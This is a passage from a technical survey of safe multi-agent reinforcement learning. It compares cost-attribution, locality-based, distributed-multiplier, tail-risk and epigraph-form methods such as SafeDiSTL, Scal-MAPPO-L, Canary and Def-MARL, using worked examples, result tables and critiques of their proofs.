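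Constant but unequal shares would avoid this reversal, but agents would still weight the team's cost differently. With the shares from step 2 in the table, robot 1 would weight it by $1.8\lambda$ and robot 3 by $0.3\lambda$. Training could then settle at a policy where robot 1 gives up six times as much reward as robot 3 to reduce the cost by the same amount. The team would do better if robot 3 took on some of robot 1's share of the reduction. Equal shares avoid this problem because every agent weights the cost by $\lambda$.

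The sensitivities also discard direction, so a robot pushing the package away from the obstacle gets as large a share as one pushing equally effectively towards it. This does limited harm because the first robot's push also makes the increment smaller, and the advantage compares that increment with what usually happens. The shares also depend on units. If one robot's commands are on a different scale from the others', its derivative and its share relative to theirs change by the same factor.

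The shares also don't match the timing of the increments they divide. In the table, the shares at step 2 divide the increment at step 2 but mostly reflect influence on the deepest breach, at step 5. A robot that steered the package towards the obstacle long before the collision is assigned part of the collision's cost only if it still has influence when the collision happens. The cost advantage can attribute a robot's share to its earlier actions, but it can't move that share to another robot.

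### Results on three tasks

Zheng and colleagues tested SafeDiSTL on three simulated tasks, with six training seeds for each method:

- In transport, three robots push a package around one, two or three obstacles to a goal.
- In navigation, four agents pass through two barriers while staying close enough together to communicate.
- In traffic control, six agents each decide how many vehicles to let from their region into a shared city centre, which must not hold more than about 8,786.

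The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the team reached the goal without a violation. For traffic, it gives completed trips relative to MAPPO, which ignores cost. The figures after ± are standard deviations across seeds.

| Method | Transport, 1 obstacle | 2 obstacles | 3 obstacles | Navigation | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 8.8 ± 4.4 | 2.5 ± 1.3 | 1.0 ± 0.8 | 0.8 ± 1.0 | 1.00 ± 0.01 |
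| MACPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.4 ± 2.0 | 0.48 ± 0.01 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 7.0 ± 3.7 | 4.5 ± 0.9 | 2.2 ± 1.0 | 32.8 ± 8.6 | 0.43 ± 0.02 |
| SafeDiSTL with equal shares | 0.2 ± 0.4 | 0.2 ± 0.3 | 0 | 2.6 ± 2.6 | 0.79 ± 0.02 |
| SafeDiSTL | 35.6 ± 9.6 | 16.2 ± 11.0 | 3.5 ± 2.3 | 43.9 ± 4.4 | 0.71 ± 0.07 |

In transport, SafeDiSTL's safe-success rate was 1.6 to 5.1 times that of MAPPO-Lagrangian, the better of the two constrained baselines. The lowest ratio comes from the version with three obstacles, where the difference was 1.3 percentage points with a standard error of about 1.0, so it could well be chance. The 11.1% improvement that Zheng and colleagues report for navigation is a difference of 11.1 percentage points, or about a third more safe successes. In traffic, SafeDiSTL completed 50% more trips than MACPO and 68% more than MAPPO-Lagrangian, and all three kept the centre almost entirely below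 its limit.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the shares. The constrained baselines assign a cost to violations at every step instead of only to new maxima, and they train a separate network for each agent, whereas SafeDiSTL trains one network for all agents. The MAPPO-Lagrangian baseline also resets its multipliers before each agent's update, which weakens enforcement of the constraint. MACPO seems not to have learned the transport task. It never reached the goal, yet it violated the constraint in more than 90% of episodes with one obstacle, slightly more often than MAPPO.

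The version with equal shares is a much better test, since it keeps the network and the cost definition and changes only how the cost is divided. With one obstacle, it avoided violations in 74% of episodes but reached the goal in only 0.5%, compared with 82% and 42% for the full method. A deadlock would produce this pattern. Switching to the Adam optimiser for the multiplier raised the safe-success rate with equal shares from 0.2% to 5.6%, still far below the full method's 35.6%.

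Equal shares also did badly in navigation, but not because of a deadlock. The agents reached the goal in 54% of episodes and stayed connected in under 3%. When Zheng and colleagues instead applied a cost for violations at every step, the agents stayed connected in 90% of episodes but reached the goal in only 13%. So with equal shares, the team mostly violated the constraint or mostly failed the task, depending on how the cost was defined. Attributed costs balanced the two much better.

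In traffic, equal shares did better than the full method, with 0.79 of MAPPO's trips compared with 0.71. Both kept the time above the limit to 0.5% of MAPPO's or less. Attribution therefore can't explain the improvement over the baselines there. Much of it probably comes from applying a cost only at new maxima, since equal shares with per-step costs gave just 0.39, although that figure varied widely between seeds. How the cost is divided may matter less in traffic because every region affects the centre in much the same way, by sending vehicles into it.

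### Where the gradients come from

SafeDiSTL needs to know how each action changes later states, so in practice it needs a differentiable simulator. Contact between objects is difficult to differentiate, and the transport simulator uses smoothed contact forces. Where the dynamics aren't differentiable, Zheng and colleagues suggest estimating the derivatives from extra simulations. This may be practical because the algorithm needs shares only at steps where the worst violation increases. In transport, each of the three robots chooses a force with two components, so each such step would take six extra partial runs, and an episode with 20 such steps would take 120. Doing this for a real robot would require an accurate model, and Zheng and colleagues haven't tested the method on real robots.

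The method's MAPPO-style update also comes with no trust-region guarantee, and even a perfect division of the cost wouldn't change that.

### Separate limits and large populations

Some methods give each agent its own multiplier instead. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Task Offloading in Wireless Edge Networks* (2025) turns a problem with shared constraints into a constrained problem for each agent, so that any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can handle the inner loop while the multipliers adjust more slowly. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent adjusts its multiplier after every episode, using the constraint score it observed. Separate multipliers are easy to run without central control, but if the limit is on the team's total, they lead to the best policy only if the individual limits are set so that all the multipliers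 are equal.

With hundreds of similar agents, the identity of each one may not matter. In *Constrained multiagent reinforcement learning for large agent population*, Ling, Singh and colleagues (2022) study problems where interactions depend only on how many agents of each type are involved. They found that standard Lagrangian methods perform poorly on these problems because the methods don't identify which agents contribute most to violations. Their solution, fictitious multi-agent reinforcement learning, reduced violations in maritime traffic and vehicle routing and needed much less data than earlier methods.

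When the cost is based on a count, each agent's effect on it is easy to calculate. If a shipping zone has room for 10 vessels and contains 12, the excess is 2, and removing any one of the 12 would reduce it by 1. Vessels outside the zone have no effect. The individual effects add up to 12, six times the actual excess, so an algorithm that assigned each vessel its full effect as a cost would not preserve the total, whereas SafeDiSTL does. This isn't necessarily a fault, because each vessel needs to learn the effect of its own choice.

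For very large populations, Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2024) go further and replace the individual agents with a distribution over states and actions. They prove that this approximates the original constrained problem and derive the size of the error. Neither approach suits the three robots with the package, because each robot's effect depends on which side it pushes from.

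## Surrogates computed from local information

MAPPO and its constrained variants train a critic on the global state, even though each agent may later act only on its own observations. With 100 agents that each observe 20 numbers, the critic takes 2,000 inputs, most of which have little to do with any one agent's cost. A table with an entry for each joint state and action would need about $10^{60}$ entries, even if each agent had only two local states and two actions.

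Collecting the global state is easy in a simulator but harder when agents keep learning after deployment, because every agent must then send its observations to one place at every step, and the links may be slow or unreliable. *Scalable Constrained Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives both reasons for developing Scal-MAPPO-L, a version of MAPPO-Lagrangian in which agents train on local interactions. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning under Constrained Communications* (2026) introduces DG-MAPPO for the same reasons. Its agents learn and act using only messages from their peers.

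### Truncating the advantage

Suppose the state consists of one local state per agent, and draw a graph that links two agents if the state or action of one directly affects the other's next local state. Agent $i$'s neighbourhood $N_i$ contains the agent itself and all agents at most $\kappa$ links away. (This $\kappa$ has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient in the corrected bound, which we write as $\nu$ in this section.)

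A truncated action value ignores everyone outside the neighbourhood. Ying and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities*, define it by fixing the distant agents' states and actions at arbitrary values $\bar s$ and $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$. For agent $i$'s cost, this gives

$$\hat Q^i(s_{N_i}, \mathbf{a}_{N_i}) = Q^i\big(s_{N_i}, \bar s;\ \mathbf{a}_{N_i}, \bar{\mathbf{a}}\big).$$

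The truncated advantage $\hat A^i$ is this value minus its average over the neighbourhood's current policies.

A relay of three agents in a line shows how a local surrogate can omit an agent's effect on a distant cost. Agent 1 releases a vehicle with probability $p$. Agent 2 forwards it with probability $f$ or else diverts it out of the network. If the vehicle reaches agent 3, agent 3 incurs a cost of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $p = f = 0.5$, agent 3's true cost is $0.9^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.2025$. If agent 1 raises $p$ to 0.6, the cost rises by 0.0405. The joint surrogate predicts this rise exactly with $\kappa = 2$ but predicts no change with $\kappa = 1$, because agent 1 is then too far away, at two links, for its action to appear in agent 3's advantage.

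In a longer relay where every intermediate agent forwards half the vehicles, each extra link multiplies the effect by 0.45. At ten links, the same change in $p$ raises the cost by only 0.00007. But if the intermediate agents forward every vehicle, the effect at ten links is 0.035, about 500 times as large. The graph is the same in both cases, so we can't determine from the graph alone which agents are safe to ignore.

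### The decay assumption

To bound the truncation error in general, let $C_{ij}$ be the most that agent $j$'s current state and action can change the distribution of agent $i$'s next local state, in total variation distance. We assume that:

- each agent's next local state depends only on agents at most one link away, and the local states are drawn independently;
- each agent's policy reads only its own local state;
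- agent $i$'s cost at each step is between 0 and 1 and depends only on its own local state and action;
- every row of the matrix $C$ sums to at most $r$, with $\gamma r < 1$.

After $t$ steps, agent $j$'s influence on agent $i$ is at most the corresponding entry of $C^t$. That entry is zero if the two are more than $t$ links apart, and each row of $C^t$ sums to at most $r^t$. Agents outside the neighbourhood therefore can't affect agent $i$ until step $\kappa + 1$, and their combined effect from then on is limited:

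$$|Q^i - \hat Q^i| \le \varepsilon_\kappa = \sum_{t=\kappa+1}^{\infty} (\gamma r)^t = \frac{(\gamma r)^{\kappa+1}}{1-\gamma r}.$$

If $r$ is 1 or more, discounting alone still bounds the error by $\gamma^{\kappa+1}/(1-\gamma)$. This bound is rarely useful. With $\gamma = 0.99$, getting it below 1 would take a neighbourhood that extends 458 links.

The second assumption matters because Scal-MAPPO-L uses $\kappa$-hop policies, so an agent's action can depend on the states of agents $\kappa$ links away. Information can then cross $\kappa$ links in a single step, and an agent just outside the neighbourhood can affect agent $i$'s cost at the next step. Enlarging $\kappa$ doesn't help unless policies also react less to distant agents than to close ones. Influence therefore has to fade with distance in both the environment and the policies. Zhang and colleagues make two assumptions about how correlation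 decays with distance and use them to bound the information lost by truncating the advantage.

*A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL* separates these two sources of influence for problems with average rewards. It bounds the influence matrix by

$$H^\pi = E^{\mathrm{s}} + E^{\mathrm{a}}\,\Pi(\pi),$$

where $E^{\mathrm{s}}$ measures how strongly the next state responds to the current state, $E^{\mathrm{a}}$ how strongly it responds to actions, and $\Pi(\pi)$ how strongly the policy responds to the state. Earlier bounds took the worst case over all joint actions, which is too pessimistic if the policy never chooses those actions. The paper also replaces the limit on row sums with a weaker requirement, that the spectral radius of $H^\pi$ (its largest eigenvalue in absolute value) is below 1. Suppose agent 1 depends on itself with strength 0.5 and on agent 2 with strength 0.8, while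 agent 2 depends on itself with strength 0.5 and on agent 1 with strength 0.1. The first row sums to 1.3, so the row-sum test fails, but the spectral radius is about 0.78.

Any condition that involves the policy can stop holding during training. An untrained policy may hardly react to the state, so $\Pi(\pi)$ may start near zero and grow as the agents learn. In the relay, a reward for deliveries would push $f$ towards 1, and a neighbourhood that was large enough at the start would become too small.

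Decay occurs naturally in some systems. Radio signals, for example, weaken with distance, and *Signal attenuation enables scalable decentralized multi-agent reinforcement learning over networks* (2025) uses this to justify local learning for radar networks, in which each radar must choose its transmission power. By contrast, *Transformer-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Long-Range Interactions* (2025) studies networks where local actions have complex effects far away. A small $\kappa$ would be a poor choice for such networks, however much it reduced computation.

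### How much slack the bias uses up

The surrogate multiplies advantages by changes in the policy, so an error in the action values matters only to the extent that the policy changes. The error $Q^i - \hat Q^i$ has a range of at most $2\varepsilon_\kappa$, so the argument that bounded the cross-agent term for weakly linked agents gives

$$|L - \hat L| \le \frac{2\alpha\,\varepsilon_\kappa}{1-\gamma},$$

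where $L$ and $\hat L$ are the full and truncated joint surrogates for agent $i$'s cost, and $\alpha$ is the largest total variation distance between the old and new joint policies in any state.

This bias is linear in the step, like the cross-agent term that MACPO leaves out. An algorithm therefore can't rely on a KL penalty to cover it and must keep part of the budget in reserve.

The next table shows how the reserve trades off against computation for $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. The agents are arranged on a square grid, each with two local states and two actions. The largest possible true cost is 10.

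| $\kappa$ | Agents in neighbourhood | Entries in a table of $\hat Q^i$ | Reserve if $r = 0.5$ | Reserve if $r = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1,024 | 0.74 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 13 | 67 million | 0.33 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 25 | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ | 0.15 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 61 | $5.3 \times 10^{36}$ | 0.03 | 1.0 |

With a budget of 1 and $r = 0.5$, moving from one link to three cuts the reserve from 74% of the budget to 15%. With $r = 0.8$, the reserve would take up almost the whole budget even with five links. Like the other bounds in this subject, these are worst-case figures, and the actual bias may be far smaller.

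*Distributed Scalable Coupled Policy Algorithm for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises tabular methods for this growth in storage and notes that errors in the table carry over into the policy gradient. A neural network avoids the table, but it adds its own approximation error, and it has more inputs to learn from when the neighbourhood is larger. The best $\kappa$ for a fixed amount of data may therefore be smaller than the one with the least truncation bias.

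### Scal-MAPPO-L and its guarantees

Scal-MAPPO-L combines the truncated advantage with the sequential update. Each agent's local objective takes the trust-region bound and adds the bound on the truncation error. For the reward, an objective of this kind has the form

$$\hat L^m - \nu\, D_{KL}^{\max}(\pi^m \| \bar\pi^m) - B_\kappa,$$

with $\hat L^m$ as agent $m$'s truncated reward surrogate and $B_\kappa$ as the allowance for truncation. Zhang and colleagues claim that if the agents optimise $\kappa$-hop policies one after another, the joint policy improves and the safety constraints hold.

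The guarantee for the reward depends largely on how $B_\kappa$ behaves for small steps. If $B_\kappa$ is constant, an agent that keeps its policy has an objective of $-B_\kappa$, so the bound guarantees only that the return falls by no more than $B_\kappa$. If it shrinks in proportion to the step, as in the derivation above, keeping the policy gives an objective of zero and the usual argument for improvement works. Improvement is then guaranteed only where the agent's surrogate rises faster than the possible bias.

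The cost claim has to pass the test that MACPO's lemma failed. In the two-agent game from the earlier counterexample, the agents are direct neighbours, so $\kappa = 1$ covers the whole team and there is no truncation error at all. If agent 2's cost bound still averages over agent 1's current policy, agent 1 can push agent 2 over its budget exactly as before. The claim can therefore be true only if the bound contains the neighbours' policy changes as well as agent $i$'s own:

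$$J^i(\bar{\boldsymbol\pi}) \le J^i(\boldsymbol\pi) + \sum_{m \in N_i} \hat L^{i\leftarrow m} + \nu \sum_{m=1}^{n} D_{KL}^{\max}(\pi^m\|\bar\pi^m) + \frac{2\alpha\,\varepsilon_\kappa}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\hat L^{i\leftarrow m}$ is the truncated version of agent $m$'s effect on agent $i$'s cost. An allowance for lost information concerns agents outside $N_i$, so it can't replace the sum over neighbours. The practical algorithm, Scal-MAPPO-L, is a Lagrangian method. MAPPO-Lagrangian penalizes each agent only for its own costs, and if Scal-MAPPO-L keeps that design, its agents have no incentive to keep their neighbours' costs within their limits.

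Locality makes the correction practical to compute. With 100 agents and one cost each, the full corrected rule needs 10,000 cost constraints per round of updates. On a square grid with $\kappa = 1$, each agent checks at most five costs, so a round needs at most 500 constraints.

In Ying and colleagues' method, agent $i$'s policy gradient already uses truncated action values shared by every agent in its neighbourhood, so with a positive weight on agent 2's cost, agent 1's update would count the harm it does to agent 2. They prove that with exact gradients the method converges to a stationary point at a rate of $T^{-2/3}$ after $T$ iterations. With sampled data, reaching accuracy $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, and leaves an approximation error of order $\phi_0^{2\kappa}$, where $\phi_0$ is between 0 and 1. However, the method must estimate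 how often each local state and action occurs, which is hard when there are many of them.

Zhang and colleagues tested Scal-MAPPO-L on three simulated robot tasks: an ant, a many-segment ant and a pair of coupled half-cheetahs. It performed considerably better once $\kappa$ reached 3, coming close to MAPPO-Lagrangian and beating it in some environments.

These tasks are a weak test of truncation, though. In the ant task, four agents control two joints each. Four connected agents are never more than three links apart, so if $\kappa$ counts links between agents, $\kappa = 3$ already gives every agent information about the whole team. The improvement then shows that the missing information was useful, not that a small neighbourhood is enough in a large system. The joints also belong to one rigid body, so a push on one leg moves the torso and affects all the other legs at once. A network of hundreds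 of agents with measured decay would be a much better test.

### Graph networks and larger teams

Scal-MAPPO-L cuts off information at a fixed distance. SS-MARL, a framework from 2025, instead uses a graph neural network that learns what information to pass between agents. Each agent summarises its local observation, combines the summary with those of its neighbours, and may repeat the combining step over several layers. After $\kappa$ layers, an agent's summary can contain information from up to $\kappa$ links away but no farther, the same limit as for a $\kappa$-hop policy.

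The same weights work for any number of neighbours, which is an advantage over a table or an ordinary network. A policy trained with a few agents can then run with many more, without resizing or retraining the network. STACCA, the transformer-based framework in the long-range-interaction paper, is similarly meant to carry over to entirely different network layouts.

A policy that satisfies its constraints in training may exceed its budget on a larger team. Suppose an agent has a budget of 1 and each nearby agent adds 0.2 to its expected cost. With four agents nearby during training, its expected cost is 0.8. If the larger team is more crowded and eight agents are nearby, the same behaviour costs about 1.6. If the larger team keeps the same spacing, the number of nearby agents doesn't change and the cost may remain near 0.8. Researchers who test a policy with more agents therefore need to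 report density as well as team size.

SS-MARL trains agents with constrained joint policy optimisation under local observation and can handle several constraints at once. This method avoids MACPO's problem if the constraint uses joint cost advantages, but not if it uses marginal ones, no matter how much the agents communicate.

### Agreeing on a shared price

When agents share a budget, no agent can tell from its own costs whether the team is over the limit. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (Kahe and Kebriaei, 2024) addresses this by giving each agent its own policy parameters and its own estimate of every Lagrange multiplier.

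Their agents minimise an average cost per step instead of maximising a discounted return. Agent $i$ has an objective cost $c^i$ and a constraint cost $g^i_k$ for each constraint $k$, and the team's average constraint cost must not exceed $b_k$. With $\hat\lambda^i_k$ as agent $i$'s estimate of the multiplier, the team minimises the long-run average of

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[c^i(s,\mathbf{a}) + \sum_k \hat\lambda^i_k\big(g^i_k(s,\mathbf{a}) - b_k\big)\Big].$$

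If all the estimates are equal, this is the ordinary Lagrangian with one price per constraint.

Agents can bring their local multiplier estimates into agreement by repeatedly averaging them with their neighbours' estimates. For example, three agents in a line have constraint costs of 0.9, 0.3 and 0, so the average is 0.4, which is within the budget of 0.5. All three start with a multiplier of 1 and adjust it by half of their own excess or slack, which gives 1.2, 0.9 and 0.75. The first agent has raised its multiplier although the team is within budget. The agents then average with their neighbours. Each end agent gives its neighbour a weight of one third and the middle agent weights all three equally, so the estimates become 1.1, 0.95 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.95 before and after averaging, which is the multiplier a central controller would have calculated. Further rounds bring all three estimates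 closer to 0.95, but until they agree, the agents give different weights to the same team cost.

Kahe and Kebriaei prove that the multipliers reach consensus and that their algorithm converges to an equilibrium point. They also analyse whether that point is feasible and how far it falls short of the exact solution without restrictions on the form of the policy. Their assumptions are fairly strong:

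- Every policy gives every action a positive probability and is twice continuously differentiable in its parameters, which lie in a compact convex set.
- Under any joint policy, every state remains reachable from every other, and the process doesn't fall into a fixed cycle. This excludes a robot that can break permanently.
- Costs are bounded and independent across time steps. Read literally, this would exclude most physical systems, since a robot near a wall now will probably be near it at the next step.

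The method also uses more global information than its name might suggest. The agents keep their costs, parameters and multipliers local, but each agent's policy takes the full state as input. Scal-MAPPO-L instead restricts the state information each agent uses. A large network with a shared budget would need both kinds of locality, and the budget would need a margin to cover the truncation bias and any remaining disagreement between the agents' multipliers.

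Even perfect agreement doesn't close the duality gap, as Kahe and Kebriaei acknowledge when they choose to solve the dual problem.

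## Average budgets, rare disasters and zero violation

A budget on expected cost doesn't limit how much the cost varies between runs. Suppose two joint policies both have an expected cost of 1. Under the steady policy, a run costs 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. Under the disaster-prone policy, a run costs 100 with probability 0.01 and nothing otherwise.

| | Steady | Disaster-prone |
|---|---|---|
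| Mean cost | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 0.5 | 9.95 |
| Chance of a cost above 10 | 0 | 1% |
| Average cost of the worst 2% of runs | 1.5 | 50 |

A budget of 1 permits both policies. The surrogate cost doesn't distinguish between them either, because it estimates the change in the mean, which is zero when switching from one to the other. A batch of 50 runs of the disaster-prone policy also has a 60% chance of containing no disaster, in which case the agents appear to have used none of their budget.

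The surrogate method works for any expected discounted sum of per-step costs, though, not only for averages of the original cost. One way to impose a different requirement is therefore to find a per-step cost whose expected discounted sum expresses it.

### Changing the penalty to limit tail risk

*Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang, 2023) does this for multiplier methods. The agents have separate rewards but share a safety function $C(s)$ of the joint state, which is positive when the state is unsafe. The usual penalty is $\lambda C(s)$. Since $C$ can be negative, time spent well inside the safe region can offset time spent outside it.

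They replace $C(s)$ in the penalty with one of two other functions:

$$\mathbf{1}[C(s)\ge\alpha] - \delta \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max(0,\ C(s)-\alpha) - \delta.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so its average is a probability. If the multiplier method brings the average penalty down to zero or below, the indicator version enforces a chance constraint, and the other version limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of $C$ over the worst $1-\beta$ fraction of cases:

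$$\Pr\nolimits_{s\sim d_{\boldsymbol\pi}}\big(C(s)\ge\alpha\big)\le\delta, \qquad \text{CVaR}_\beta \le \alpha + \frac{\delta}{1-\beta}.$$

For example, with $\beta = 0.9$, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the worst tenth of cases can average at most 0.3. The CVaR bound is valid for any $\alpha \ge 0$ but tight only if $\alpha$ is the level that $C$ exceeds with probability $1-\beta$. Tabas and colleagues estimate that level from a trial run with $\alpha = 0$.

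Both penalties are per-step costs, so a critic can learn their values, and the surrogates from earlier sections apply without new theory. The cross-agent problem also remains, because a per-agent surrogate leaves out the other agents' effect on the probability of a violation.

The probability in the chance constraint is a share of discounted time, not the probability that a run contains a violation, because the states come from the normalised visitation distribution $d_{\boldsymbol\pi}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the constraint still holds if every run spends its first ten steps in violation, or if every run enters an unsafe state at step 230 and stays there forever. The indicator also assigns the same cost to slight and severe violations, whereas the CVaR penalty grows with severity.

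To limit the probability of breaking *any* of several constraints, the indicator must be 1 whenever at least one function exceeds its threshold. Tabas and colleagues define it as 1 only when all the functions exceed their thresholds, which would leave most violations uncounted.

The experiments used two simulated agents whose goals lay outside the safe region, with five training runs per method. For a chance constraint with $\alpha = \delta = 0.1$, the indicator penalty enforced the limit better than the original penalty. In the CVaR test, the modified penalty brought the bound to its target, while the original produced an overly cautious policy with lower reward. The original penalty required an average $C$ of at most zero, which happened to be stricter in this task than the chosen CVaR limit, so the result doesn't show that average constraints are cautious in general.

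Training also went better with separate critics for reward and cost, combined using the current multiplier. A single critic for the penalized reward becomes outdated whenever the multiplier changes.

### Adding the variance to the surrogate

Canary, the single-agent algorithm in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, limits the probability that a whole run's cost $C(\tau)$ exceeds a limit $\ell$. Tangri and Calliess start from Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

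$$\Pr\big(C(\tau) - \mu \ge x\big) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + x^2}, \qquad x > 0.$$

Setting $x = \ell - \mu$ and requiring the right-hand side to be at most $\varepsilon$ gives the constraint

$$\Big(\frac1\varepsilon - 1\Big)\sigma^2 \le (\ell - \mu)^2, \qquad \mu \le \ell.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.02$, Cantelli's condition requires the mean to be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. With $\ell = 10$, the steady policy passes, since its mean plus seven standard deviations is $1 + 7\times0.5 = 4.5$. The disaster-prone policy fails because the same sum is 70.6, although its cost exceeds 10 in only 1% of runs and so satisfies the original 2% requirement. It would also fail a CVaR limit of 10 on the worst 2% of runs. Cantelli's condition is the strictest of the three, and any policy that meets it also meets the other two.

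Canary needs a surrogate for the variance, which isn't a discounted sum of per-step costs. The second moment $\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)^2]$ can be written as one, however, by keeping track of the cost so far:

$$y_t = \sum_{u<t}\gamma^u C_u, \qquad C(\tau)^2 = \sum_t \gamma^t\big(\gamma^t C_t^2 + 2y_tC_t\big).$$

The bracket is a new per-step cost. It depends on $y_t$ and $\gamma^t$, so both become part of the state. Let $\hat\mu$ be the predicted mean (the current cost plus its surrogate) and $\hat\mu_2$ the predicted second moment, computed in the same way from the new cost. Canary's surrogate constraint is then

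$$\Big(\frac1\varepsilon-1\Big)\big(\hat\mu_2 - \hat\mu^2\big) - (\ell-\hat\mu)^2 \le 0,$$

which the algorithm enforces along with $\hat\mu \le \ell$ and a limit on KL divergence.

One advantage of the variance is that more of the data helps to estimate it. In a batch of 100 runs with $\varepsilon = 0.02$, only about two runs fall in the tail, but every run with a nonzero cost helps to estimate the mean and variance. This is an advantage only if most runs have some cost. Under the disaster-prone policy, the variance is as hard to estimate as the tail, because both depend on the same 1% of runs.

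Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on three simulated tasks with 30 seeds and a 2% limit on violation probability. The next table gives the percentage of seeds whose average violation probability over the second half of training was within the limit, followed by the mean reward. CVaR-CPO constrains CVaR, and the CPO baseline uses an indicator cost.

| Task | Canary | CVaR-CPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
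| Ant with a limited battery | 100%, 81 | 0%, 123 | 0%, 203 |
| Reaching a goal among hazards | 87%, 4.0 | 87%, 6.4 | 0%, 12.1 |
| Crossing an icy lake | 87%, 0.67 | 53%, 0.93 | 7%, 0.96 |

Canary was at least as reliable as the baselines in every task, but its reward was lower. Much of the reliability comes from slack in Cantelli's inequality. In the first two tasks, every seed ended up violating Canary's own constraint, but most still met the 2% limit. Baselines with a stricter target might have closed part of the reliability gap.

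A multi-agent version would need three additions:

- **Joint surrogates for both moments.** In the two-agent game with $k = 0$, suppose both probabilities rise from 0.5 to 0.6. Agent 2's own surrogates predict a mean of 0.27 and a second moment of 0.243, but the true values are 0.324 and 0.292. A sequential update would have to add each agent's effect to running totals for $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\mu_2$, then check the constraint on the totals, because the constraint itself doesn't split into a sum over agents.
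- **A shared record of the cost so far.** With a team cost, $y_t$ depends on what every agent has done. The critics can use it during training, but policies that depend on it would need someone to broadcast it during operation.
- **An account of correlated failures.** If ten agents each have a cost variance of 1, the variance of their total is 10 when they fail independently and 100 when they always fail together. Separate variance limits for each agent can't distinguish these cases.

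### Why a zero budget destabilises multipliers

If costs can't be negative, an expected cost of zero means the cost is zero in practically every run. A zero budget therefore rules out rare disasters, but it makes multiplier methods hard to train.

A multiplier falls only while the cost is below the budget. The cost can't be below a budget of zero, so the multiplier never falls. In the earlier one-step example, where the risky action has a reward and a cost of 1, a policy that still explores will occasionally take that action. The multiplier rises each time, even though a value just above 1 is enough to outweigh the reward. By the time it reaches 100, the penalty for one risky action is a hundred times the reward, so the gradients become large and erratic.

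In *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) point out that the official MAPPO-Lagrangian code avoids this by using a multiplier learning rate of $10^{-7}$. Even 100,000 updates with an average cost of 1 would raise the multiplier by only 0.01. The method then amounts to a fixed penalty that depends on the multiplier's initial value.

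### Def-MARL: replacing the multiplier with a target

Zhang and colleagues developed Def-MARL to avoid the multiplier. Its agents minimise a shared task cost $G$, the negative of the return. Agent $i$ is unsafe whenever a function $h_i$ of its local observation is positive. Let $h(\boldsymbol\pi)$ be the largest value that any $h_i$ takes during a run. Like SafeDiSTL's running-maximum cost, $h(\boldsymbol\pi)$ depends on the worst moment, but Def-MARL requires it to be at most zero in every run instead of keeping its average within a budget.

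The epigraph form adds one variable, a target $z$ for the task cost:

$$\min_z\ z \quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_{\boldsymbol\pi}\ \max\big\{h(\boldsymbol\pi),\ G(\boldsymbol\pi) - z\big\} \le 0.$$

The inner minimisation searches for a policy that is safe and meets the target, and the outer one finds the lowest target for which such a policy exists. Because $z$ is subtracted from the task cost instead of multiplying a violation, changing it doesn't make the gradients larger.

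During training, a policy network takes the target $z$ as an input and learns to solve the inner problem for many random values of $z$. At each step, the target falls by the task cost the team incurs, so it always applies to the cost still to come. When the agents act, they only have to choose $z$.

The main theorem states that the agents can search for the team's target separately. Each agent finds the smallest target $z_i$ at which it would itself be safe, and the team uses the largest of these. The theorem assumes that different targets lead to different task costs.

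The proof has a gap. It shows that raising the target never increases the *team's* worst violation, then applies this to each agent individually. But a higher target can shift the danger from one agent to another. Suppose a forklift crosses the paths of two robots, and the team's only choice is how long to wait, $s$, between 0 and 3 seconds. Let

$$G = 5 + s, \qquad h_1 = \min(3s-1,\ 2-s), \qquad h_2 = 5-5s.$$

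| Target $z$ | Best wait $s$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $\max\{h,\ G-z\}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | −5 | 0 |

If targets range from 0 to 9, each one leads to a different wait, so the assumption holds. Robot 1 is safe at $z = 0$, and robot 2 first becomes safe at $z = 5$. The theorem's rule therefore gives 5, where robot 1 is unsafe. The correct target is 7. To fix this, the agents could test the same target together and raise it until all of them report that they are safe. They can search for the target by repeated halving, with each agent sending one yes-or-no message per trial.

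Training also has a problem similar to MACPO's. Agent $i$'s advantage comes from the larger of its own worst violation and the team's excess over the target, so an action that endangers only another agent doesn't count as unsafe. Most of the tests couldn't reveal this, because a collision between two agents is a violation for both.

### Def-MARL's results

Zhang and colleagues compared Def-MARL with MAPPO-Lagrangian and InforMARL on eight simulated tasks, using three seeds per method and 32 starting positions. They ran InforMARL with three different fixed penalties on violations. Def-MARL used the same settings throughout and had the best combination of safety and task cost in every task. The baselines were either unsafe or inefficient, depending on the size of the penalty. With a larger multiplier learning rate of 0.003, MAPPO-Lagrangian's training was less stable than Def-MARL's.

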